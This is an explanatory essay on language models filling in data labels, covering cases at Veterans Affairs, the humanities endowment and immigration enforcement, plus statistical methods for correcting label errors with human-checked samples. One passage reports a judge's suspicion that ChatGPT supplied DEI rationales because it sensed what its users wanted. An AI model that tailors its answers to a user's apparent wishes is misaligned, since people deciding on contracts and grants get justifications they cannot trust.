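In Pipal and colleagues' test on North Carolina voters, Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned the wrong race to about one in nine of the voters it labelled. A stronger model could use more clues, but a name doesn't determine a person's race. Two people called Michael Johnson may differ in race, and any model that sees only the name has to give both the same answer or guess at random.

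For a group estimate, an analyst can allow for such errors by keeping the probabilities or checking a sample, but neither step corrects the entry in an individual's file. Suppose an applicant declined to state her ethnicity and the lender's model filled it in. Whoever opens the file next will probably take the entry for her own answer. If it is wrong, she is the person best placed to correct it, but she may not know it exists. If it is right, the lender has recorded something she chose not to disclose. A more accurate model would make fewer wrong entries but would more often record what applicants chose to withhold.

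## Three United States government cases

In 2025, three parts of the US government acted on values that software had filled in about contracts, grants and job applicants. Unlike the experiments described so far, which stop at an error's effect on an estimate, these cases extend to cancelled contracts, lost grants and a shorter training course. The evidence is much stronger for some steps between error and outcome than for others.

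| Step | Veterans Affairs contracts | Humanities grants | Immigration recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source record | Documented: the opening part of each contract | Documented: a short description of each grant | Reported: applicants' résumés |
| Filled-in value | Documented: contract value and a "munchable" label | Documented: yes or no on DEI, with a brief reason | Reported: experienced officer or not |
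| List | Documented: a list of flagged contracts | Documented: the model's answers merged with staff ratings | Not known |
| Human check | Claimed by the developer and the department | Documented: officials overruled the agency head's objections | None reported before the decision |
| Decision | Partly documented: at least two dozen flagged contracts cancelled | Documented: over 1,400 grants terminated | Reported: a shorter course, then field offices |
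| Correction | Claimed: staff corrected the contract values | Documented: a court order, now under appeal | Reported: manual review and further training |

"Documented" means that code, records or sworn testimony support the step. "Claimed" marks a statement by the people responsible, and "reported" marks information from unnamed officials. DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, a loose term for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination. The Trump administration ordered agencies to stop funding such efforts.

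### Veterans Affairs contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to more than 9 million US veterans. In February 2025, an executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA had 76,000 contracts by its own count, or 90,000 according to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who joined the review in March. Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, and had no background in government or health care. On his second day, he finished the first version of a script to sort the contracts, written with AI's help.

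ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the contracts the code had flagged, and interviewed Lavingia. It published its findings in June 2025 and also published a commentary on the prompts.

For each contract, the script gave an OpenAI model only the first 10,000 characters. ProPublica puts this at about 2,500 words, though at six characters a word, including the space, it is closer to 1,700. These opening pages contain little more than summary information. Other OpenAI models could process over 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract.

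In a first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value from documents, a form of enrichment. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the model had an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it picked an irrelevant number from the page. Public databases such as USASpending already held the correct values, so looking them up there would have been more accurate.

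The error was also easy to spot. The 1,100 values add up to about $37 billion, and sorting the column would have shown the same figure more than a thousand times. A format check alone would have missed the error. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors, but ProPublica reports this only as his account. It is not known whether a wrong value influenced any cancellation.

In a second pass, the model used the same opening pages to classify whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. The prompt's instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and flag work that VA staff could do themselves. They didn't define "core medical/benefits" or specify which consultants were necessary. Nearly every justification mentioned direct patient care, and about a third included the claim that the VA could handle the work in-house.

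The model applied these criteria literally, which gave some strange results. It flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices, on the grounds that connectivity was several layers removed from clinical care and that staff could probably provide it. It also flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services", although in one case it described the work as essential to accurate medical records and billing.

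One contract shows how missing information became a definite label. The first pass returned "not found" for every field. In the second pass, the model had no evidence of anything clinical, so it assumed the contract was for administrative support and labelled it "munchable". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text describes them as critical safety devices. A rule that sent every contract with empty fields to a person would have caught this case.

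Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt in response to errors, but ProPublica found that all the clarifications about past mistakes concerned contracts that the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought that at least one set of clarifications probably followed a complaint from someone at DOGE that the script wasn't aggressive enough. Revisions of this kind tend to make the model miss fewer contracts that it should flag, but wrongly flag more of the others.

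Nobody has published an error rate for the labels. ProPublica showed the material to half a dozen experts in AI and government procurement, who all called the script flawed, but ProPublica doesn't report a check of a random sample. Contract values would be simple to check because they have a right answer, but "munchable" labels would be harder because experts would first have to agree on what the word meant. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, pointed out that deciding what the VA could do in-house requires knowledge of medicine, management and available staff. Lavingia accepted that contractors might be better placed to do some of the work his prompt listed as easy to bring in-house.

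#### From the list to the cancellations

Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list of contracts with the munchable ones at the top. He said that no contract ended without human review, and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA's press secretary also said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

Several VA employees, speaking anonymously, said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. One recalled getting just a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Both limits applied to requests that DOGE made before Lavingia arrived, so they show the pressure on staff but not how anyone reviewed his list.

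The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025 the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall, and ProPublica had identified at least two dozen that were both flagged and cancelled. The share of flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled by then was therefore between about 1% and 30%. It would be as high as 30% only if the script had flagged every cancelled contract, which is unlikely because DOGE was already picking out contracts before the script existed.

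The cancelled contracts ProPublica found included maintenance of a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, analysis of blood samples for a research project, and tools for measuring and improving nursing care. According to a later ProPublica article, the script tagged these contracts before the VA cancelled them. That order is consistent with the label having influenced the decision, but doesn't prove it.

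Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King then asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. They wrote that the department had never provided a complete and accurate list of cancelled contracts, and that a list it shared in May was full of errors. Without an accurate list, nobody outside the department can match the labels to the decisions. The VA defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and declined to say whether it would keep using the script.

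### Humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and teaching. In early April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Scholars and academic associations sued, and their lawsuit produced emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The fullest account is federal judge Colleen McMahon's 143-page ruling of 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

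#### Three sets of labels

The NEH's own staff made the first set of ratings after the executive orders of January 2025. They reviewed grants going back to January 2021 and marked each one "high", "medium", "low" or "not applicable" for its relation to DEI, environmental justice or what the orders called gender ideology.

Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two DOGE employees with no experience of grants or the humanities, made the second. Before they first met the agency's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot". He sorted the results under headings including "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later testified that they reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, an advocacy group's page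 on the case, points out that the searches included no comparable terms such as "white" or "heterosexual".

The third set came from ChatGPT. According to McMahon, Fox used it to look for more grants to cancel among those staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in each description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

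*Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, an index of court exhibits published by the American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, gives the number of descriptions as 1,162. DOGE's list of grants from the Biden years had 1,295 entries at that point. Either staff had rated most grants "not applicable", or Fox also ran ChatGPT on some that staff had rated as related to DEI.

Almost every feature of this prompt made a "Yes" more likely. The words "at all" set the lowest possible threshold, and it is hard to imagine a humanities project that involves no culture, history or group of people. ChatGPT could not answer "unclear", and it saw only a short description. If staff had already found most of the grants that were actually about DEI, few would remain among those rated "not applicable", and a second search would produce mainly false alarms. The same happens in the loan example, where false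 statements are rare.

These are some of the reasons that ChatGPT gave for a "Yes", as the ruling quotes or describes them.

| Project | Reason for the DEI label |
|---|---|
| Digitising radio broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" |
| An edition of all surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | Adds to understanding of Roman history and law |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
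| A museum pavilion for a whale skeleton | Creates an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | The industry influenced local officials |

The whale skeleton's description used the word "inclusive" about visitors, which ChatGPT seems to have treated as a sign of a political programme. The plastics history has no visible connection to DEI. McMahon separates such cases from grants with some logical link to DEI, including a study of deaths at government boarding schools for Native American children and a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust.

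The testimony of Michael McDonald, then the agency's acting chairman, is the closest thing to a reference label. Lawyers showed him examples from the spreadsheet, and he agreed that several did not involve DEI. One was a project to digitise historical books with movable flaps, which ChatGPT had described as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". Because the lawyers chose the examples, his answers can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole list.

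#### Did ChatGPT supply the reasons it was asked for?

McMahon suggests an explanation for the weak reasons. Given what courts know about these tools' tendency to hallucinate, she writes, it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted grounds for calling grants DEI, and had supplied them. Her suspicion is reasonable, because chatbots tend to go along with what a user seems to want, but she raises it only in passing and the ruling cites no test of it.

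The wording of the prompt could explain many of the answers, even if ChatGPT did not guess what the user wanted. Asking for any relation "at all" encourages far-fetched ones. The format also put the verdict before the explanation, so unless the model had reasoned beforehand, the explanation could only justify an answer it had already given. ChatGPT could have detected the repetition only if Fox sent the requests within one conversation or the system carried information over from earlier ones.

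Anyone with the exhibits could test these explanations by sending a model the same descriptions, with a definition of DEI added to the prompt and "at all" removed. If the strange labels largely disappeared, the prompt would be the main cause. The test would be most informative with the model Fox used in March 2025, because a current model might answer differently.

#### How the labels became decisions

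Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings into lists that marked each grant "Yes" or "No" for DEI and had a column headed "DEI Rationale". McDonald received the lists without being told that ChatGPT had written the reasons. He testified that he hadn't known this and didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate.

He still objected, writing to Fox on 1 April that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the stated reason showed no DEI component. In the same email he conceded that the decision belonged to DOGE. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. A person with the right knowledge had therefore read the reasons and noticed that some made no sense, but he had no power to act on it.

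Fox and Cavanaugh had the power but used little of the evidence. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each grant's description, amount and unpaid balance, and read no applications. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step". McMahon found no evidence of meaningful review after that step, and neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

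For some grants, the officials' own views would probably have led to the same result. Under oath, Fox defended the label on the film about slave labour, saying that the film's focus on marginalised female voices made it inherently related to DEI. ChatGPT's answer matched what he already thought, so it is hard to say that the answer caused the decision.

The government also cancelled grants for reasons other than their labels. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its "to cancel" lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, among them projects to publish the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government terminated solely because the review identified them as related to DEI. This figure covers the whole process, including the staff ratings, so it isn't the number of grants that ChatGPT put on the list.

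About 420 grants must therefore have been cancelled on other or additional grounds. McDonald testified that the aim was to start afresh and presume that all open grants from the Biden years needed review. Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, testified that the DOGE employees had made clear they were also looking for grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. A "No" therefore gave a grant little protection. A "Yes" ruled a grant out, since by Cavanaugh's account a grant related to DEI couldn't go on the "keep" list.

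Fox sent the termination notices under McDonald's name, and they concealed this process from grantees. The version reproduced in the ruling cites the agency's needs and priorities and the president's agenda, but doesn't mention DEI, ChatGPT or anything about the individual project. So a museum that lost its grant over the word "inclusive" could not point out the mistake. The consequences could be serious for individual scholars too. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing a book about a temple theft, alleges that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job as a condition of the grant it then cancelled.

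#### How the evidence came out, and what the court decided

The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. In December 2025 McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more. Those documents and later testimony revealed the use of ChatGPT. The record may still be incomplete. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes a motion in which the plaintiffs allege that McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh discussed official business on the messaging app Signal without preserving the messages.

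McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment, because the government had withdrawn money from private speech based on its viewpoint. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials had selected grants to terminate by characteristics such as race, sex and religion. And DOGE had no legal authority to terminate NEH grants.

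None of these grounds depends on how many labels were wrong. McMahon calls many of the classifications incoherent, but holds that this doesn't matter, because DOGE set out to eliminate grants that it associated with disfavoured ideas. Under this reasoning, eliminating grants from a perfectly accurate list of DEI grants would have been just as unconstitutional. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids agencies to act arbitrarily, and the quality of the labels might have mattered more to those claims. The ruling therefore sets no standard for how accurate a model's labels must be. That question falls under the legal duties discussed later.

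The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the court ordered the government to rescind the terminations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. An earlier order had put the terminations on hold in summer 2025. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August.

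### Immigration and Customs Enforcement recruits

The evidence for the third case is much weaker. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, from January 2026, relays an NBC News report based on two unnamed officials. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, was hiring rapidly in the autumn of 2025. According to the officials, it used an AI tool to scan résumés for applicants who had worked as law enforcement officers.

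That label determined which training a recruit received. Experienced officers took a four-week online course, while everyone else was supposed to spend eight weeks at a federal academy in Georgia. The officials said that the tool assigned the short course to everyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including people who had been some other kind of officer and people who had only written that they hoped to become an ICE officer. Most new applicants ended up in the experienced group, and ICE sent many of those recruits to field offices without the academy course.

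In The Independent's account, the officials called the tool AI but did not identify it as a language model. A keyword search would produce the error they described. A language model that read the whole résumé would normally distinguish a police officer from a loan officer, although it could make the same mistake if it were instructed to look for the word "officer". The case is therefore evidence about automated labelling in general and may not have involved a language model.

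Mistakenly sending a newcomer to the online course is more dangerous than mistakenly sending an experienced officer to the academy. The officer loses a few weeks, but the newcomer may start work without the training that the job requires. Searching for a common word finds nearly everyone with police experience, but it also wrongly labels many newcomers as experienced. The high share of recruits labelled as experienced could have served as a warning if anyone had compared it with earlier hiring.

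The officials said that ICE began to fix the problem immediately after discovering it, by reading new recruits' résumés manually and bringing people back to the academy. They added that field offices give further training before officers go out on the street, and that the affected recruits had probably received it. They didn't know how many people had missed the proper training, or how many of those had begun making arrests. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, did not immediately respond to The Independent's request for comment.

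### How common such cases are, and what the models changed

The public learned of these cases through a leak, a lawsuit and two officials who spoke to reporters. An agency that checked its model's labels and found them accurate, or one whose wrong labels nobody noticed, would be unlikely to come to light in these ways. All three cases also date from a single year under one administration, when agencies were cutting spending or hiring very quickly. They show that a filled-in cell can lead to a serious decision, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, even within the US government.

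It is also hard to know what would have happened without the software. The ICE case is the easiest to judge, if the officials' account is right, because a person who read the résumés would have put many recruits on the longer course, as staff did once they discovered the error.

In the NEH case, roughly 97% of the Biden-era grants that DOGE sorted into "keep" and "cancel" lost their funding. Because so few kept it, ChatGPT's answers can have changed the outcome for only a small number of grants, unless a slower process would have spared many more. A researcher could partly test this with the exhibits. Among grants that staff had rated "not applicable", they could compare how often the government cancelled those that ChatGPT marked "Yes" and those it marked "No". If the two rates were almost the same, the answers probably served mainly to justify cancellations that officials would have made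 anyway.

If the VA script covered all 76,000 contracts and flagged 2,000 of them, about 16 of the 600 cancelled contracts would have been flagged by chance, even if the labels had nothing to do with the cancellations. ProPublica found at least 24 flagged contracts among the cancellations it could identify, but it didn't have a complete list, so the real overlap is probably larger. Even a strong link wouldn't show that the labels caused the cancellations, because reviewers who wanted to cut administrative contracts could have picked many of the same ones without the labels.

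The models made both reviews much faster. Lavingia said that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days, and Fox obtained a written reason for each grant without opening any applications. Without a model, officials would have had to take longer, review fewer records or cancel without individual reasons. The evidence doesn't show which they would have chosen.

Newer models can read an entire contract in one prompt and would probably extract its value correctly far more often than the VA's older model did. But they would still have had to guess which jobs VA staff could take over and how strong a connection to DEI had to be to count.

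## Correcting estimates with a sample checked by people

In each of the three government cases, a qualified person could have roughly estimated the error rate of the software's labels by checking a few hundred randomly chosen records. Such a random subset, in which every record has both a reference label and a model's label, is called a *validation sample*. An analyst can also use it to correct an estimate, by measuring the model's average error in the sample and subtracting it from the result for the whole table. The results are valid even with a poor model, because the method measures the errors rather than assuming they are small. Published tests disagree, though, on whether the model's labels then add any information beyond the human labels.

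### Measuring the error and subtracting it

The lender's model flags 9.25% of 10,000 loan files when the true rate of false statements is 5%. Suppose the lender draws another 500 files at random from the same loan book, has the model label them and has an expert read them. The expert finds false statements in 27 files (5.4%), while the model flags 48 (9.6%). The model's rate in the checked files is 4.2 percentage points too high. Subtracting 4.2 from 9.25 gives a corrected estimate of 5.05%.

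Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave a general theory for corrections of this kind. For a mean, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j - \hat Y_j\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of unchecked records (10,000), $n$ is the number of checked records (500), $\hat Y$ is the model's label and $Y$ is the reference label. Both labels are 1 for a false statement and 0 for none. The first average contains the model's bias. The second estimates the same bias with the opposite sign, so the bias cancels on average. The theory requires no assumptions about the model and also covers quantiles and the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions.

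For a linear regression with the model's label as the outcome, Ludwig and colleagues correct the coefficients with a second regression. The analyst regresses the model's labels on the predictors in the unchecked records, regresses the model's errors on the same predictors in the checked records, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. (Their printed formula has a plus sign, but their text describes subtraction, which is correct given how they define the error.) In the earlier example where the model missed more false statements at the second branch, the measured gap was 4 points and the average errors differed by −6 points. Subtracting −6 from 4 gives the true gap of 10 points.

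### How much precision the model's labels add

The correction is itself an estimate from only 500 files, so it adds uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out the variance of the corrected rate from the model's sensitivity and specificity. In the loan example it is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat Y)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y-\hat Y)}{n} = \frac{0.0839}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.0507}{500} \approx 0.00011,$$

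and the square root gives a standard error of 1.05 percentage points. If the lender ignored the model and used only the expert's 500 labels, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 500}$, or 0.97 points. The basic correction removes the bias, but the result is slightly less precise than the one the lender could have had without a model.

The model's labels don't help in this form because its errors are too common relative to false statements. False statements occur in 5% of files and labelling errors in 5.25%, so the expert's sample measures the errors no more precisely than it measures the false statements. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) shows that, in general, the basic correction is strictly worse than the plain average of the human labels when the variance of $Y - \hat Y$ exceeds the variance of $Y$. Here the variances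 are 0.0507 and 0.0475.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the model's labels a weight, $\lambda$. For a mean, the weighted estimate is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat Y_j\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the expert's rate alone, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the basic correction. The model flagged 9.6% of the checked files and 9.25% of the others, which suggests that the checked files happened to include slightly too many false statements and that the expert's 5.4% is probably a little high. But only about half of flagged files contain a false statement, so the estimate should be lowered by only about half the difference in flag rates. The best weight $\lambda$ in this example is 0.46, and the estimate becomes 5.4 + 0.46 × (9.25 − 9.6), or 5.24%.

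| Estimate | Standard error | Expert labels needed for the same precision without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's labels alone | 0.97 points | 500 |
| Basic correction | 1.05 points | about 430 |
| Weighted correction | 0.76 points | about 820 |

In practice the analyst has to estimate the best weight from the data. A more accurate model would increase the gain. If specificity rose from 95% to 99%, the weighted correction would have a standard error of 0.54 points, and 500 checks would give the same precision as about 1,640 checks without the model's labels.

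### Choosing which records to check

So far every file has had the same chance of being checked. *Design-based supervised learning*, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* introduced, allows the chances to differ as long as the analyst knows them. It replaces each record's label with

$$\hat Y_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \hat Y_i\right),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if a person checked record $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the record would be chosen for checking. The analyst then uses these corrected values as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

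If the expert checks 500 of the 10,000 files at random, $\pi$ is 0.05, and each error the expert finds counts 20 times. Unchecked files and checked files that the model labeled correctly keep the model's label. A checked file that the model wrongly flagged gets 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19, and one where it missed a false statement gets 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20. These values make no sense for a single applicant, but their average over all 10,000 files is an unbiased estimate of the share with false statements.

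The full method also replaces $\hat Y$ with a prediction from a small statistical model, fitted on the checked records to estimate the reference label from the language model's label and the other columns. In the loan example, this model would give a flagged record about a 49% chance of containing a false statement, which has much the same effect as the weight $\lambda$. Each record's prediction comes from a model fitted without that record's reference label. Across 18 labelling tasks, the method had low bias and close to the intended coverage.

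Giving files unequal chances of being checked lets the lender concentrate the expert's checks where the errors are. If the expert reads 250 flagged and 250 unflagged files, $\pi$ is about 0.27 for flagged files and 0.028 for unflagged ones, and dividing by these numbers corrects for the imbalance. The standard error falls to about 0.53 points with the same 500 checks. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because the 250 unflagged files will typically contain only one or two missed cases, each of which counts for 36 files.

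*Confidence-driven inference* uses the model's own confidence to choose the records. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, first ask the model for a label, then ask how likely the label is to be right. As people check records, a second program learns how the stated confidence relates to the actual errors, and records with larger expected errors get a higher chance of being checked. The estimate combines both earlier ideas. For a mean, it averages

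$$\lambda \hat Y_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \lambda\hat Y_i\right).$$

They tested this with GPT-4o on five quantities, using 500 human labels for each and aiming for 90% coverage. In the next table, a gain of 30% means that 500 human labels gave the same precision as 650 would have given alone.

| Quantity | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, basic correction | Coverage with uncorrected model labels |
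|---|---|---|---|
| Link between hedging words and politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Link between words like "we" and politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and headlines that treat global warming as serious | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news texts | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news texts | 64% | 61% | 90% |

GPT-4o agreed with the human labellers more closely on the global warming task than on the other two. Even so, the uncorrected estimate for that task was in the wrong direction, and none of its intervals contained the right value. Both corrections had coverage of 89% or more on every task.

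The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing records by confidence, because the basic correction it uses also lacks the weight $\lambda$. In the loan example, where every file is equally likely to be checked, adding the weight alone turns a loss of 13% into a gain of 64%. The abstract's claim that results will be no less accurate than with human labels alone is also too strong. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that when confidence is badly judged, people can end up checking the wrong records, and the estimate can be worse than one from a plain random sample.

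### Keeping the model's probabilities

A statement gets the same flag whether a model puts the chance that it is false at 51% or 99%. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested whether a correction works better if the analyst keeps the full set of probabilities. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to give a probability for each category when classifying news sentences (fact or opinion), online comments (hate speech or not) and reports of protests (by type). They then ran the same regressions with the probabilities and with only the most likely label.

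Without human labels, the probabilities gave more accurate coefficients in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. When Wang and Li added a correction, the probabilities did so in all nine. Keeping the probabilities reduced the typical error by 3.4–20.8% with the basic correction and by 0.6–4.1% with design-based supervised learning. The second range is lower partly because that method already learns how far to trust a label. Even with that method, keeping the probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed by roughly 6–12% on the news and protest data, at the smaller sample sizes Wang and Li highlight. On the hate speech data, the reduction ranged from about 6% with Claude Sonnet 5 to almost nothing with GPT-5.6 Luna.

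The gain comes from information in the probabilities beyond the top label. Five people had judged each news sentence, and when a model labelled a sentence as factual with a higher probability, more of the five generally agreed with the label. In a simulation where the probabilities contained no such extra information, the gain disappeared. The probabilities are easy to keep if the model supplies them, but the labelling functions in BigQuery and Snowflake return only the label.

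These results also confirm that the basic correction can give larger errors than the human labels alone. With 450 human labels on the protest reports, the typical error was 5.19 percentage points using only those labels. The basic correction gave slightly larger errors for all three models when it used their top labels (5.21 to 5.40 points), but smaller errors when it used their probabilities (4.38 to 4.53 points).

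The uncorrected labels did better still on the protest reports, with errors of 3.41 to 4.06. Their bias was evidently small, and a correction based on 450 human labels added more noise than the bias it removed. This will happen more often as models improve. But an analyst needs a checked sample to find out whether the bias is small, and the uncorrected estimate has no valid measure of how wrong it might be. On the news sentences, the learned correction reduced Qwen3-32B's errors from 12–17 points to about 11.

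### What happened when researchers tested 21 remedies

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the study of 37 labelling tasks described earlier, also tested ways of preventing wrong conclusions. It combined three ways of choosing records for people to label with three uses of those labels: on their own, mixed with the model's labels, or as the basis for a correction. For remedies that used a model, it also compared three ways of choosing the model, making 21 remedies in all. The number of human labels ranged from 25 to 1,000.

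Mixing the two kinds of label without correction, using human labels where they existed and the model's elsewhere, left false positives at 30–38%, because mixing keeps most of the model's bias. In the loan example, adding the expert's 500 labels to the model's 10,000 lowers the estimated rate only from 9.25% to 9.07%. Both corrections reduced false positives, and confidence-driven inference brought them to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But missed effects rose by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixing.

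Most of that increase comes from using a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty. Suppose the true rate is 5% at one branch and 8% at another, with 5,000 files each. If the lender treats the model's labels as correct, the difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the lender will almost always find it significant. With 250 checks per branch, the basic correction has a standard error of about 2.1 points and would miss the difference about 70% of the time. However, a difference that came only from the model's errors would look just as significant in the uncorrected analysis.

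Baumann and colleagues advise using the uncorrected mix when missing a real effect would be worse than finding a false one, for example in a replication. This advice is hard to accept, because a significant result is weak evidence if the method finds an effect in about a third of the cases where there is none.

Their most striking result is that human labels alone often did best. With only 100 of them, false positives were around 10%, but a sample that small rarely produces a significant result of any kind, so the low rate is unsurprising. The result for 1,000 human labels is stronger because, at any given rate of false positives, using them alone missed fewer effects than any method that added a model's labels.

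### When a correction beats human labels alone

Ludwig and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with bills from the US Congress. In the simulation described earlier, they used the human labels for 250 of the 5,000 bills in each sample to correct the estimates. The correction removed almost all the bias. Median coverage after correction was about 93% with each of the four models. Coverage was at least 90% in all but the worst 5% of analyses, where it had fallen as low as 38% without correction. They report that the corrected estimate always had a smaller average error than an estimate from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with as few as 125 labels.

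Ludwig and colleagues measured how far an estimate was from the one based on all the human labels, while Baumann and colleagues counted how often a result's statistical significance changed. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because a more precise estimate with valid confidence intervals should also detect more real effects.

Two differences in the data probably matter more, and the first is how common the category is. The bill topics that Ludwig and colleagues report each cover 13–28% of the bills, so the model's errors can easily be rarer than the topic. Baumann and colleagues split their tasks into 250 yes-or-no questions, some from schemes with dozens of categories. When a category is rare, a model's errors can outnumber the true cases, as they do in the loan example, and the model's labels then add little or even do harm.

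The other difference is the share of records that people checked. Ludwig and colleagues had 19 unchecked bills for every checked one. In at least seven of Baumann and colleagues' tasks, 1,000 human labels covered 40% or more of the texts, so a model's labels could add little. A correction is therefore most useful when the table is large, the category is fairly common and the model labels it well. For a small table or a rare category, an analyst may do as well by paying for more human labels and not using the model.

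The lender can tell which case it is in by computing the standard error both ways from the same 500 files. It should use the version with the smaller standard error, even if the other gives the result it wants.

A correction also limits the kind of manipulation that Baumann and colleagues documented. Ludwig and colleagues point out that once the analyst has corrected for their errors, every model and prompt can be used to estimate the same quantity, which the human labels define. The estimates still differ by chance, so a determined researcher could pick among them, but they no longer differ because one prompt is more biased than another.

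### What the checked sample has to be like

The guarantee depends on knowing each record's chance of being checked. If the expert checks only files from the first branch, the measured error is +4.25 points. Subtracting it from the second branch's measured rate of 13.25% gives 9%, which is further from the true rate of 15%. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tests corrections based on skewed human samples, such as those with too many conservatives or highly educated people. It notes that a skewed sample does little harm when the effect under study is similar in every group, but an analyst can rarely be sure of that beforehand.

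Even a random sample may contain too few people from a small group. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, 500 checks will include about ten of its members, and at a 5% rate the expert would probably find no false statements among them. Correcting the group's estimate with the average error for all applicants would leave any error specific to the group in place. Fang and colleagues recommend stratifying the checked records, which means drawing a set number from each group of interest. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes sending more of the checks to the groups where the model turns out to be least reliable, then correcting each group's average separately.

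For the same reason, setting the sample size as a share of the table can mislead. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* says that expert labels for 5–10% of the records are typically enough. At 5%, 10,000 loan files would get 500 checks, but 1,000 files would get only 50. Those 50 would contain two or three false statements, far too few for a useful correction.

The correction also treats the reference labels as right. If the expert overlooks one false statement in five, the corrected rate will settle at around 4% instead of 5%, however many files the expert reads. Wang and Li make the same point about systematic errors in human labels. Gligorić and colleagues warn that paid online workers may themselves use a language model, in which case their labels could share the errors they are supposed to reveal.

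If an analyst uses the checked records to improve the prompt, the model may do better on those records than on the rest. Fang and colleagues therefore advise keeping the checked records out of prompts and training. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using one validation sample both to choose the model and prompt and to correct the estimate. This saves money, but it is safer to split the sample and use a separate part for each task. If a vendor replaces the model, the old sample measures the errors of a model no longer in use. The lender can have the new model label the same 500 files and compare its labels with the expert's original reading.

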